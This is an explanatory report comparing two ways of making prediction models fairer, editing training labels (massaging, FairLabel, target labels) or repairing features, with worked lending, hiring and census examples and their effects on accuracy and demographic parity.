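# Editing labels or editing features to make predictions fairer, and what each does to the incentive to predict accurately

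## What a fairness method can change in the training data

Banks, employers and courts use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail. These models apply patterns found in records of past cases to new ones. The records reflect the inequalities of the society that produced them, and models built on them tend to pass those inequalities on. For example, according to a survey by Pessach and Shmueli (2020), Amazon discovered that its hiring system was discriminating against women, particularly for software jobs. One suspected reason was that most of the historical records described male developers.

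Among the many methods for narrowing such gaps between groups, two families edit the data before training. One edits the labels, which are the outcomes the model learns to predict. The other edits the features, which are the descriptions of people the model predicts from, and leaves the labels as recorded.

### A lending model

A bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its files hold one row for each past borrower. Some columns give the borrower's income, existing debts and years of credit history at the time of application. These are the features, written together as X. Another column holds the recorded label, Y, which is 1 if the borrower later repaid and 0 if they defaulted. In supervised learning, software fits a rule to rows where the bank already knows Y, and the bank then applies the rule to people whose Y it does not know.

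Fitting requires a measure of how bad a wrong guess is, which statisticians call a loss. A common choice is squared loss. If the rule gives a person with features x a score r(x) between 0 and 1, the loss on that row is (r(x) − Y)². The software adjusts the rule to minimize the total loss over the training rows. Suppose 100 past borrowers had identical features and 80 of them repaid (Y = 1). Giving them all a score of 0.6 produces an average loss of 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20. A score of 0.8 lowers the average to 0.16, and no other score does better. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) sets out the general result that expected squared loss is lowest when r(x) = E[Y | X = x], the frequency of positive labels among people with those features.

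The bank then picks a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it. This decision is the prediction, Ŷ. A threshold of 1/2 is right when both kinds of mistake cost the same. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should approve only applicants who score above 0.8.

This procedure uses only the data in the table, so the loss compares the score with whatever number is in the label column. If someone changed ten of the twenty defaults to repayments, the best score for that group of borrowers would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, even though none of them had repaid any more money.

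### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

The sensitive attribute, A, is the group membership across which people judge fairness, such as race or sex. Deleting A from the data before training often does very little to reduce discrimination, because other features, called proxies, stand in for it.

Many weak proxies can together reveal group membership. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is almost no evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such features. Suppose men and women are equally numerous, and each feature follows a bell curve whose average differs between the sexes by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best guess from one feature is right 54 percent of the time. With a hundred independent features it is right 84 percent of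 the time, and with four hundred about 98 percent. If group membership helps lower the loss, training on enough of these features will recover it, and the bank will end up with essentially the same model it would have had without the deletion.

Some proxies are hard to foresee. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) describes a search of anonymised New York taxi records for drivers who were inactive at the five Muslim prayer times. The search found four drivers who might fit. Timestamps can therefore hint at a driver's religion even when the data doesn't record it.

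Deletion can also do harm. Pessach and Shmueli give the example of an employer that hires on scores from the SAT, a US college admissions test. In their example, candidates from a disadvantaged group who score about 1100 do as well in the job as candidates from a privileged group who score 1400, perhaps because they faced a harder path to the same test. A single cut-off would turn away good candidates from the first group and admit weaker ones from the second. A model could fit the right adjustment only if it had access to A or a good proxy for it.

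### Demographic parity and the 80 percent rule

Since deleting a column guarantees nothing about the decisions, most methods start from a condition that the decisions themselves must meet. The one that matters most for editing data is demographic parity, equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) for all groups a and b.

Here Ŷ = 1 always stands for the favourable decision. (Credit models often use 1 for a default, which turns everything round.)

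The two rates are rarely exactly equal, so people measure the gap between them as either a difference or a ratio. Suppose the bank approves 120 of 200 applicants from group a and 42 of 100 from group b. The rates are 60 and 42 percent, so the difference is 18 percentage points and the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Six more approvals in group b would raise the ratio to 0.80, and eighteen more would make the rates equal.

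The 0.80 figure comes from 1978 US hiring guidelines. Under this rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few applicants. An employer can also defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by validating it, for instance with data showing that it predicts job performance.

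Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned the rule into a formula that computer scientists could work with. In the notation used here, a data set has disparate impact if

P(Y = 1 | A = 0) / P(Y = 1 | A = 1) ≤ 0.8,

where A = 0 marks the minority group. The formula leaves out the regulation's exceptions, including the one for statistical significance, as they acknowledge. It also applies to recorded outcomes as they stand in a table, before anyone has trained a model. The same ratio with Ŷ in place of Y measures the decisions of a model.

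The rule's official standing in the United States is now weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact violate the Constitution because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, then announced that it had removed the 1978 guidelines from its regulations. The Justice Department's opinion does not change the underlying statute or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC projected in its agenda that it would issue a final repeal of its interpretive rules in November 2026, effective January 2027, the National Law Review reported. The 80 percent figure still matters for reading the research because many papers use it as a benchmark.

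Demographic parity does not depend on Y. If the 120 people approved in group a and the 42 approved in group b are exactly the ones who would repay, the bank has made no mistakes but still fails the test. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but selects carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The company passes the test, but the careless hires do worse on average, and their group acquires a bad record that the company created.

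### The recorded label and the true outcome

So far we have treated the label as the outcome the bank cares about. A decision-maker wants to know the true outcome, Y*, but the recorded label may measure it badly. For the bank, repayment is close to Y*, although the bank sees it only for people it lent to. In other settings, the gap between the label and Y* is wide.

Label bias is error in the recorded labels that differs between groups. The standard example comes from criminal justice. A court considering bail wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. No one can observe that directly, so developers train models on arrests. Suppose 20 percent of people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest 60 percent of the reoffenders in the first group and 30 percent in the second. If no innocent person is arrested, the recorded rates are 12 percent and 6 percent. A model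 that predicts arrests perfectly will rate the first group as twice as dangerous as the second, even though both reoffend at the same rate.

In hiring, Y* is how well an applicant would do the job, and the available labels match it to different degrees. If the label is whether a past applicant got the job, the model learns to imitate earlier recruiters, including their prejudices. Performance reviews carry over the biases of managers. Sales figures can also be biased, although they look more objective. Barocas and colleagues point out that customers may respond better to some salespeople than to others, and that a workplace can be hostile to some staff. Some labels don't have this problem. For example, a court can record exactly whether a defendant turned up.

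Errors in labels are also more dangerous than errors in features. If every applicant understates their debts by a tenth, training puts a little more weight on each reported dollar, and the predictions come out the same. Training can't correct errors in the label this way, because the loss is calculated by comparing predictions with the label. Barocas and colleagues say that bias in the definition of the target is "guaranteed to bias the predictions" relative to what the designers meant to predict, whereas bias in other attributes need not.

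Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label, P(Ŷ = Y), so a researcher who has changed the labels can compute it against either the original labels or the new ones. A reported accuracy therefore means little without knowing which labels were used.

A tilde marks anything a fairness method has changed. Feldman and colleagues use several of the same letters for different things, so their formulas need translating into this report's notation.

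| Symbol | Meaning | In the lending example | Symbol in Feldman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | sensitive attribute | sex or race | X |
| X | features as recorded | income, debts, credit history | Y |
| X̃ | edited features | the same columns after a change | Ȳ |
| Y | recorded label | repaid or defaulted, as filed | C |
| Ỹ | edited label | the label after a change | none |
| Y* | true outcome | whether the person would repay | none |
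| Ŷ | prediction | approve or refuse | g(Y) |

### Where a method can intervene

A designer can act at several points to move Ŷ towards parity. Pessach and Shmueli group the methods by whether they act before, during or after training.

Before training, the designer can edit the labels and train on (X, Ỹ). The best-known technique is massaging, which flips selected labels until the groups have equal rates of favourable labels. The designer can instead edit the features and train on (X̃, Y). Feature repair, for example, transforms the features until they no longer reveal A. A method can also do both and train on (X̃, Ỹ).

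Reweighting, the third option at this stage, leaves every entry in the table unchanged but makes some rows count for more in the total loss. Its effect can be similar to that of label editing. If, among the 100 borrowers with identical features, each of the 80 who repaid counts double, the best score rises from 80/100 to 160/180, or about 0.89, much as if someone had changed some defaults to repayments. The records are still true, but the score no longer estimates how often such people repaid.

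During training, the designer can change the learning algorithm. One approach adds a penalty to the loss that grows with how much information the predictions carry about A, and the weight on that penalty sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. Another, for models built as a tree of yes-or-no questions, favours questions that separate good borrowers from bad while revealing little about the group. Both approaches still train the model to predict Y, but they trade accuracy against a second goal.

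After training, the designer can keep the score as it is and change the decision threshold, for example by setting a different one for each group. The score is still an estimate of E[Y | X = x], and the adjustment is visible in the thresholds.

People who edit labels think the recorded outcomes reflect discrimination, or at least that a model should not learn to reproduce them, so they change what counts as a correct prediction. People who edit features want training to keep rewarding the prediction of recorded outcomes, and they try to make predictions fairer by limiting what the inputs reveal about group membership.

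## The case for editing the labels

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, explain why they change labels with the example of an employment bureau that wants software to match new candidates to jobs. The bureau has years of records on job candidates and counts a past match as successful if the company hired the person. But companies systematically favoured white men for senior board positions, and a model trained on these records would learn to do the same. The bureau wants to predict the part of a company's interest in a candidate that has nothing to do with sex or race, so the old labels "only partially represent the task we want to learn".

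The argument for editing labels is that discriminatory past decisions produce faulty labels, which should be corrected directly. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then train on the corrected labels, and nobody has to adjust the model's decisions afterwards. If only the features were edited, a hiring model would still learn to predict the old hiring decisions.

Kamiran and Calders apply the same remedy to two other situations. In one, several interviewers survey patients at different hospitals, and the interviewer who covers Eindhoven is quicker than the others to record anxiety. A model trained on the survey would predict that people in Eindhoven are more anxious. Someone who edits those labels assumes that the difference comes from the interviewers, not the patients.

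The other situation fits the argument less well. A bank can't observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage if the applicant lost their job, so it uses ethnicity as a rough guide. The labels may be accurate, but Kamiran and Calders still want equal rates because they regard ethnic profiling as unacceptable even when it predicts well. Editing accurate labels means recording repayments that never happened, rather than correcting errors, to get a model the bank can defend.

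### Massaging, step by step

Massaging closes the gap in recorded labels, P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = b), where b is the disadvantaged group. It keeps the total number of favourable labels the same, which matters to a bank or university with a fixed number of places. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a ranker on the recorded data. This is a model that scores everyone by how likely they are to have a favourable label.
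2. Calculate M, the number of labels to change in each group.
3. Take the members of group b with unfavourable labels, sort them from the highest score down, and make the first M labels favourable.
4. Take the members of group a with favourable labels, sort them from the lowest score up, and make the first M labels unfavourable.
5. Train the final model on the edited labels.

The formula for M follows from what one pair of flips does. If the groups have n_a and n_b members, a pair lowers group a's rate by 1/n_a and raises group b's by 1/n_b. The gap therefore shrinks by (n_a + n_b) / (n_a × n_b) each time, and closing it takes

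M = gap × n_a × n_b / (n_a + n_b)

pairs, rounded up. Kamiran and Calders work through an example with five men and five women applying for jobs. Four of the men and two of the women were successful, so the gap is 0.4 and M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. The ranker gives the three rejected women scores of 40, 2 and 2 percent, and the four accepted men 69, 89, 98 and 98 percent. Massaging promotes the woman at 40 percent and demotes the man at 69 percent, which leaves three successes in each group. It picks these two because the ranker is least sure about people near the borderline, so changing their labels should do the least damage to accuracy.

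Among the same ten applicants, closing the gap between the sexes widened the gap between the ethnic groups from 58 percentage points to 100. The demoted man was the only non-native with a favourable label, and the promoted woman is a native. Before the edit, five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives had favourable labels. Afterwards, all six natives and none of the non-natives have them. Kamiran and Calders list combinations of sensitive attributes among the problems they leave open.

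The main test uses US census records on 32,650 men and 16,192 women, with a label for whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Later papers often call this data set Adult. The share of men who earned more than $50,000 is 19.45 percentage points higher than the share of women. By the formula, massaging the whole file would take about 2,100 pairs, or 4,200 changed labels, which is 8.6 percent of the records. Many fairness researchers use this data set, but it is an odd choice for massaging because the label records what people earned, not a decision someone made about them. Massaging would list about 2,100 women as earning more than $50,000 when they did not.

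### What massaging costs in accuracy

Kamiran and Calders split each data set into ten parts, changed the labels in nine, trained a model on those nine, and tested it against the recorded labels in the tenth. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how well a model trained on edited labels predicts the original ones.

On the census data, an ordinary decision tree had a gap of 16.48 points in its predictions and an accuracy of 86.05 percent. Deleting the sex column left the gap at 16.65 points. The exact figures for an improved tree come from preferential sampling, which is closely related to massaging but duplicates and removes borderline records instead of flipping their labels. It reduced the gap to 3.32 points and accuracy to 84.3 percent. Of the methods compared, massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of low gap and high accuracy. In a separate test of massaging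 with nearest-neighbour models, which classify each person by the labels of the most similar people in the training data, the gap stayed below 4 points and accuracy was between about 80 and 82 percent.

This is a smaller loss than one might expect. Kamiran and Calders prove that if a perfect predictor of the recorded labels has to narrow the gap without changing the overall rate of favourable predictions, its accuracy falls by at least

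2 × (share of people in a) × (share of people in b) × (reduction in the gap).

For the census data, a reduction of 13 points would lower a perfect predictor's accuracy by nearly 6 points, but the real tree lost less than 2. A real model's predictions for borderline people are uncertain and many are already wrong, so changing them reduces accuracy only a little and sometimes corrects an error.

The learning algorithm also affects how much the edited labels change the predictions. Decision trees readily fit the changed labels, while algorithms that resist noise tend to smooth them out. With nearest-neighbour models, both the gap and the accuracy rose as the number of neighbours increased. A flipped label that decides the prediction when the model uses one neighbour can easily be outvoted when it uses nineteen.

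Scoring a model against labels that the method treats as wrong is awkward. If the woman at 40 percent deserved the job, a model that predicts so is scored as wrong. Kamiran and Calders concede that "insisting on high accuracy may be debatable" when the labels come from a biased process. They still measure accuracy against the recorded labels because any other standard would require assumptions about who was mislabelled, and would favour methods that made the same assumptions.

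That is a reasonable way to run a comparison, but massaging itself depends on such an assumption. It treats the highest-scoring rejected women as the ones who suffered discrimination, and the scores come from a ranker trained on the biased records. The size of the gap determines the number of flips, M, without evidence of how many decisions were unjust. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, says one limit of relabelling is that users need ground truth or expert knowledge to tell whether the original labels reflect genuine outcomes or discrimination.

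### Comparing people with their neighbours

One way to get such evidence is to compare how similar people fared. *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, 2011) adapts situation testing, a method with legal origins. Investigators send out pairs of applicants who are alike except for, say, their ethnicity, and compare how they are received. Luong and colleagues look for equivalent pairs in existing records.

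Suppose a bank refused a woman a loan. An analyst finds the ten women and ten men in the file whose features are most like hers. If the bank refused eight of the women but only three of the men, the refusal rates differ by 50 percentage points. When the difference is large enough, the analyst marks the first woman as a victim of discrimination and changes her refusal to an approval before training the model.

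This can leave a gap between the groups. If women in the data have lower incomes on average, and the bank treats men and women with the same income alike, no one's label changes. Massaging would keep flipping labels until the two groups' rates were equal. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a car insurer that turns away drivers with several past accidents. They accept that it turns away more men than women, because the accident records explain the difference. They suggest building on the neighbour comparison by giving more weight to features like past accidents when deciding who counts as similar.

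Kamiran and Calders point out that massaging makes the fewest changes needed to equalise the rates, while Luong, Ruggieri and Turini keep relabelling until the labels are consistent. Kamiran and Calders think the consistent labels are probably better from a legal point of view, but find it unclear whether a model trained on them would be free of discrimination.

The comparison with neighbours works only if the features are a fair basis for calling two people similar. A woman whose income is low because her employer underpays women will resemble men with low incomes, and comparing her with those men may reveal nothing wrong. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri add causal reasoning to the method by asking what a model would have decided about the same person had they belonged to the other group.

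### Target labels

Massaging and neighbour comparison both decide which individual labels are wrong. Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2018), in *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*, avoid this by working with probabilities. They assume that behind each recorded label Y there is an unbiased one, which they call the target label. It is written Ỹ here because it comes from the designer's assumptions and not from a measurement. The model learns to predict Ỹ. Since no one has observed Ỹ, training converts each prediction of it into a prediction of Y, and calculates the loss on that:

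P(Y = 1 | x, A) = P(Y = 1 | Ỹ = 1, A) × P(Ỹ = 1 | x) + P(Y = 1 | Ỹ = 0, A) × P(Ỹ = 0 | x).

The conversion uses two fixed numbers for each group to describe the bias. In the census data with race as the sensitive attribute, 15.6 percent of one group and 26.7 percent of the other have favourable labels. Kehrenberg and colleagues set the target rate for both at the average, about 21.1 percent. They assume that some unfavourable labels in the disadvantaged group are mistakes but no favourable ones are. A person in that group whose target label is favourable therefore has a favourable recorded label with probability 0.156 / 0.211 = 0.74. In the other group the errors go the opposite way, so a person whose target label is unfavourable has a favourable recorded label with probability (0.267 − 0.211) / (1 − 0.211) = 0.07.

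The model may give a member of the disadvantaged group a 0.9 chance of a favourable label when the recorded label is unfavourable. Ordinary training then penalises the model heavily, because it gave the recorded label a probability of only 0.1. After the conversion, that probability becomes 1 − 0.74 × 0.9 = 0.33, so the penalty is much lighter. Training can therefore raise the scores of people in this group who look like good candidates, without anyone having to say which refusals were unjust.

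Kehrenberg and colleagues see this as an improvement on massaging, which needs a ranker and makes all-or-nothing changes. But their method assumes the errors are equally common throughout a group, whatever a person's job or education, and it needs a target rate that can't be estimated from the data. They recommend the average of the two recorded rates because it reduces accuracy only slightly and is easier to reach than either extreme. These are practical reasons and don't show what the unbiased rate was.

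Equal target rates in training did not produce equal rates in the predictions. For race, the main model raised the ratio of favourable prediction rates only from 0.56 to 0.62, with accuracy unchanged at 85.3 percent. With race as an added input, the ratio reached 0.89 and accuracy was 85.0 percent. For sex, the ratio rose from 0.32 to 0.65, or to 0.71 with sex as an input, and accuracy fell by slightly less than one percentage point.

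Kehrenberg and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that only bias in the labels matters for classification. They reason that a user cares about the predictions and does not need a fair version of the features. If the labels are unbiased, training will find whatever combination of features predicts them. They make an exception for cases where someone wants the cleaned features themselves, for instance to sell the data.

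Training can plausibly compensate for errors that affect everyone equally, like the understated debts in the earlier example. It is less clear that it can do so when a feature means different things in different groups and the model has no data on which group each person is in.

### FairLabel

In *FAIRLABEL*, Amazon researchers Sengamedu and Pham look for wrong labels more directly. They start from the idea that a biased decision-maker would have decided differently if the same person had belonged to the majority. They train a model only on majority records, so that it learns how decision-makers treated that group, and then apply it to the minority. Where the record shows a refusal but the model predicts an acceptance, they change the label to an acceptance. They can also do the reverse, training a model on the minority and withdrawing favourable labels from majority members whom it would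 have rejected. In both cases they can adjust the model's threshold so that the two groups' acceptance rates are close to equal.

The FairLabel paper checks whether such flips are correct by using artificial data with known labels, some of which were deliberately corrupted. At a bias rate of 20 percent, FairLabel had a correct-flip rate of 86.7 percent, compared with 71.9 percent for a baseline model trained on both groups together. Its wrong-flip rate was also higher, at 20.0 percent compared with 11.5 percent.

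Sengamedu and Pham do not define the second rate clearly, but if it is the share of correct refusals that FairLabel overturned, FairLabel could add many errors to the data. In a group with 100 unjust refusals and 500 correct ones, it would reverse about 87 of the unjust refusals and 100 of the correct ones, so more than half of its changes would be wrong.

On real data no one knows which label flips are right, so Sengamedu and Pham report only the ratio of favourable rates in the predictions. On the census data it rose from 0.31 to 0.67, still well short of the 0.8 that the 80 percent rule requires. On German credit records it rose from 0.90 to 1.03. On Compas, a data set of US defendants and whether they reoffended within two years, it rose from 0.62 to 1.16, so the method reversed the gap.

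FairLabel also assumes that the same features mean the same thing in both groups. In the earlier SAT example, a model trained on the privileged group would confirm the rejection of every disadvantaged candidate who scored 1100, even though these candidates would do the job well.

### Changing labels to question a single prediction

A person who can't show which labels are wrong may still want to know how much a decision about them depended on a few doubtful ones. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, test this by looking for a small number of label changes in the training data that would have produced the opposite prediction for that person.

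There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten labels from a file of 10,000 records, far too many to try, so Kim and colleagues rank the training records by their likely influence on the prediction. One part of the ranking borrows from linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels and the labels with the largest weights matter most. The other part measures how similarly the neural network processes the training record and the person in question. They flip the labels at the top of the list, retrain the network and check whether the prediction has changed.

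The tests covered over 1,100 cases from seven data sets. On the four larger ones, changing at most 0.1 percent of the labels reversed the prediction for between 9 and 22 percent of the people, depending on the data set. Flipping labels at random reversed it for 2.5 to 7.5 percent. Tests on the smaller data sets were limited to one flip. For German credit, one changed label reversed the prediction for 38 of 182 people, and an exhaustive search found no others.

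A reversal shows that a prediction was fragile, but not that the flipped labels were wrong, since a prediction can depend just as heavily on a few correct labels. This use of label editing also avoids much of the difficulty with the other uses, because the edited data serve only as a test and the organisation can keep training its working model on the recorded labels.

### Fair labels can still produce unfair predictions

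All methods that edit training labels rest on the expectation that a model trained on fair labels will make fair predictions. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* that such a model may still make unfair ones. They compare the gap between groups in the labels with the gap in the predictions, and call any increase from the first to the second "introduced unfairness".

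In their hiring example, a model predicts whether applicants will pass a test, using only their degree. Of the men, 80 percent studied maths and 20 percent statistics. For women the figures are the other way round. Maths graduates pass 51 percent of the time and statistics graduates 49 percent. The pass rates are therefore

- men: 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.506
- women: 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.494

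and the gap in the labels is 0.012. Suppose the model must predict either pass or fail and training uses zero-one loss, which counts every wrong answer as 1 and every right answer as 0. The best rule is to predict a pass for every maths graduate, since slightly more than half of them pass, and a fail for every statistics graduate. The model then passes 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women. A gap of 0.012 has become 0.6.

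Squared error prevents this because the best scores under it are the actual frequencies, as in the lending example. Maths graduates get 0.51 and statistics graduates 0.49, so the average scores for men and women differ by 0.012, the same gap as in the labels.

Squared error is not always enough. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, a model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course. Half the men and half the women have high aptitude. Regardless of sex, 95 percent of students with high aptitude pass the final test and 5 percent of the others do, so the labels have no gap between men and women. The model's only input, however, is the result of an earlier, biased test. All the men with high aptitude passed that test, but only 90 percent of the women with high aptitude did. Five percent of students with low aptitude passed it.

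The table gives the best scores under squared error, first when the model does not know a student's sex and then when it does.

| | Sex withheld | Women, sex given | Men, sex given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the earlier test | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Failed the earlier test | 0.095 | 0.136 | 0.050 |
| Average score | women 0.48, men 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Ashurst and colleagues print 0.01 for men who failed the earlier test, but their assumptions give 0.05.)

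A model that doesn't have a student's sex as an input must give the same score to everyone who failed the test. Some of the women who failed have high aptitude and none of the men who failed do, so that score is too low for the women and too high for the men. Adding sex as an input lets the model correct for the test's bias, which removes the gap.

This holds generally. Under squared error the best score for a model that sees A is E[Y | X, A]. Averaged over everyone in group a, that is

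E[ E[Y | X, A] | A = a ] = E[Y | A = a],

which is the group's average label. The gap in average scores therefore has to equal the gap in the labels, and training no longer gives the model any reason to add to it. Without A the best score is E[Y | X]. Its average over group a also includes what the model learned from people in other groups with the same features, so it can drift away from the group's own average.

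The guarantee covers average scores, not yes-or-no decisions. If the bank or the music school approves everyone above 0.5, the problem with zero-one loss returns. Ashurst and colleagues note that accepting people at random, with probability equal to their score, would preserve the result, but few applicants would welcome that. Outcomes such as an insurance payout need no threshold. Some individuals also lose when A is an input to the model. For example, the scores of women who passed the earlier music test drop from 0.905 to 0.903.

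Ashurst and colleagues generated random models whose structure allowed introduced unfairness, to see how often it occurs. The gap grew by more than 0.01 in 20 percent of the models under zero-one loss, and in 16 percent under losses that behave like squared error.

These results are a problem for massaging, because Kamiran and Calders want the final model to work without the sensitive attribute. They think it contradictory to use sex in decisions that are supposed not to depend on it. But withholding the attribute can bring back a gap that editing the labels had removed. The same effect may help explain why Kehrenberg and colleagues got much closer to parity for race when their model had access to race.

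The music example also contradicts their claim that only bias in the labels matters. Its labels are fair from the start, and the unfairness comes entirely from a biased feature.

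## The case for editing the features and keeping the labels

When a feature is at fault, as in the music example, the obvious remedy is to correct it and leave the labels alone. Feldman and colleagues edit the features of a whole table until they no longer reveal anyone's group, and keep every recorded label "so that the ability to classify can be preserved as much as possible".

If the edited features X̃ have the same distribution in every group, any rule that uses only X̃ selects the same share of each group, whichever algorithm produced the rule and whatever outcome it predicts. The designer gets demographic parity without changing the labels, so training still rewards predicting Y accurately. Under squared loss, the best prediction is E[Y | X̃], the share of people with the same edited features who repaid, and a bank that edits its labels loses that estimate.

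### Testing whether the features reveal the group

Feldman and colleagues imagine an employer, Alice, who makes decisions with an algorithm she wants to keep secret, and an auditor, Bob, who must check it for disparate impact. Bob can't inspect the algorithm, but he can try to predict each person's group from the features Alice uses. If nobody can predict group from those features better than chance, no algorithm working from them can favour one group.

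Bob needs a way to score his guesses. Ordinary accuracy misleads when the groups differ in size: if 90 percent of applicants are men, guessing "man" every time is right 90 percent of the time. The test therefore uses the balanced error rate, or BER, which averages the error rates in the two groups:

BER = ½ × [P(guess 1 | A = 0) + P(guess 0 | A = 1)].

Someone who always guesses "man" is wrong about none of the men and all of the women, so their BER is 1/2, the same as for a coin toss.

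To connect this measure with the 80 percent rule, treat the bank's own decisions as guesses about group membership. Read every approval as "majority" and every refusal as "minority". If the bank approves a share β of the minority and a share p of the majority, these guesses are wrong for β of the minority and 1 − p of the majority, so BER = (β + 1 − p)/2. The decisions have disparate impact when β/p ≤ 0.8, which is the same as p ≥ 1.25β. Substituting that into the formula gives

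BER ≤ (1 + β − 1.25β)/2 = 1/2 − β/8.

The lender in the earlier example approved 42 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other. Its BER is (0.42 + 0.40)/2 = 0.41, and the threshold is 0.5 − 0.42/8 = 0.4475. The BER is below the threshold, as expected when the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.70.

Bob trains the best model he can to predict A from the features. If even that model's balanced error rate (BER) is above the threshold, he certifies the data as free of disparate impact. In tests on three data sets, each in its original form and in twenty repaired versions, only a few cases were wrongly certified, all very close to the threshold.

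The certificate depends on β, the minority's approval rate, which Bob takes from existing records. A later decision-maker may approve fewer people. Suppose the lowest achievable BER is 0.45. With β at 0.42, the data pass. But a bank that approves 10 percent of the minority and 20 percent of the majority also has a BER of (0.10 + 0.80)/2 = 0.45, so the same features may permit a ratio of 0.5. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) shows that if ε is the lowest achievable BER, the ratio can fall as low as β / (β + 1 − 2ε), which is 0.81 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Only features with ε = 1/2 are safe at every approval rate. Bob also needs a good model, since a weak one would make features that reveal group membership appear not to.

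### Repairing one feature at a time

When data fail the test, Feldman and colleagues repair each numerical feature as follows:

1. Split the feature's values by group.
2. Find each person's percentile within their own group.
3. For each percentile, look up the value at that point in every group and take the median of those values. With two groups this is the midpoint.
4. Give each person the median value for their percentile.
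5. Do the same for the other features, then train a model on the repaired features and the recorded labels.

In symbols, a member of group a with value x receives

x̃ = median over all groups g of F_g⁻¹(F_a(x)),

where F_a turns a value into a percentile within group a, and F_g⁻¹ turns a percentile back into a value in group g.

They illustrate this with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. (The paper puts them at the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations is nearer the 98th.) Two people with the same original score can receive very different repaired scores. The man's 500 rises to 625, while a woman's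 500, half a standard deviation below the women's average, drops to 437.5.

Repair keeps everyone in the same order within their own group, so the model can still rank stronger candidates above weaker ones. Taking the median minimizes the total distance that values have to move. Similarly, the University of Texas admitted the top tenth of every high school class in the state, which ranks students against their schoolmates rather than all applicants.

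Repairing the features can correct for a test whose scores mean different things in different groups. In the earlier SAT example, if a disadvantaged candidate's 1100 and a privileged candidate's 1400 sit at the same percentile of their groups, repair gives both the same score, and a model without access to A can treat them alike.

A practical drawback of feature repair is that a bank has to know each new applicant's group to look up the right percentile. A model trained on massaged labels can make predictions without that information. Feldman and colleagues also remark that their repair approach resembles selection practices that have drawn legal scrutiny.

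### Stopping part of the way

Full repair may remove information that the model needs, so a designer can choose a repair level λ between 0 and 1 and move each value only part of the way:

x̃_λ = (1 − λ)x + λx̃.

At λ = 1/2, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5. Another version moves people in steps through the values that occur in the data. It can reverse the order of two people in the same group, but its results were similar.

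Partial repair can do less than λ suggests. In an example adapted from Del Barrio and colleagues, one group's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the other's between 50 and 60. Full repair moves both groups into the range 25 to 35. At λ = 0.8, each score moves 80% of the way, so the first group's scores run from 20 to 30 and the second's from 30 to 40. Anyone can still tell the groups apart perfectly because the two ranges don't overlap.

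Their alternative, random repair, fully repairs each record with probability λ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. At λ = 0.8, four fifths of the records in each group follow the same distribution. With logistic regression on the census data, random repair reached the 80 percent level at λ = 0.3 with an error rate of 20.7 percent, while the original method needed λ = 0.55 and had an error rate of 21.4 percent. A conference version of the paper, by Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues (2019), also proposes random repair as a compromise between fairness and lost information. A bank would probably struggle to defend random repair to applicants, though, because chance would decide which of two identical people keeps their original features.

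### What repair costs in accuracy

Feldman and colleagues measure accuracy as "utility", which is 1 minus the balanced error rate for predicting the recorded label. Random guessing scores 50 percent. Because they never edit the labels, the score can only refer to the recorded ones.

On the Adult census data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, full repair lowered utility from about 74 to 72 percent. On the German credit data, which cover 1,000 account holders grouped as above or below age 25, utility fell from about 72 to 50 percent, no better than a coin toss. Such a model easily passes a parity test, because approvals unrelated to the applicants will fall equally on both groups. Feldman and colleagues suspect that something about the credit decisions explains the drop, and they note that other fairness methods also lost accuracy on these data. Keeping accurate labels preserves the reward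 for good predictions, but it can't restore information that the repair removed from the features.

The third data set comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about promotion exams for firefighters. It has 118 test takers, whom the experiment divides into white and non-white. The label is whether a person's combined score reached 70 percent. Repair brought the ratio of pass rates up to the legal level, and utility fell as the repair increased. But utility here means agreement with the original exam's pass list, so every change to that list counts as an error, even if it corrects a fault in the exam. The paper acknowledges that the exam may not measure a firefighter's ability perfectly, and says that lower accuracy may be the right result when the earlier accuracy came from reproducing discriminatory decisions.

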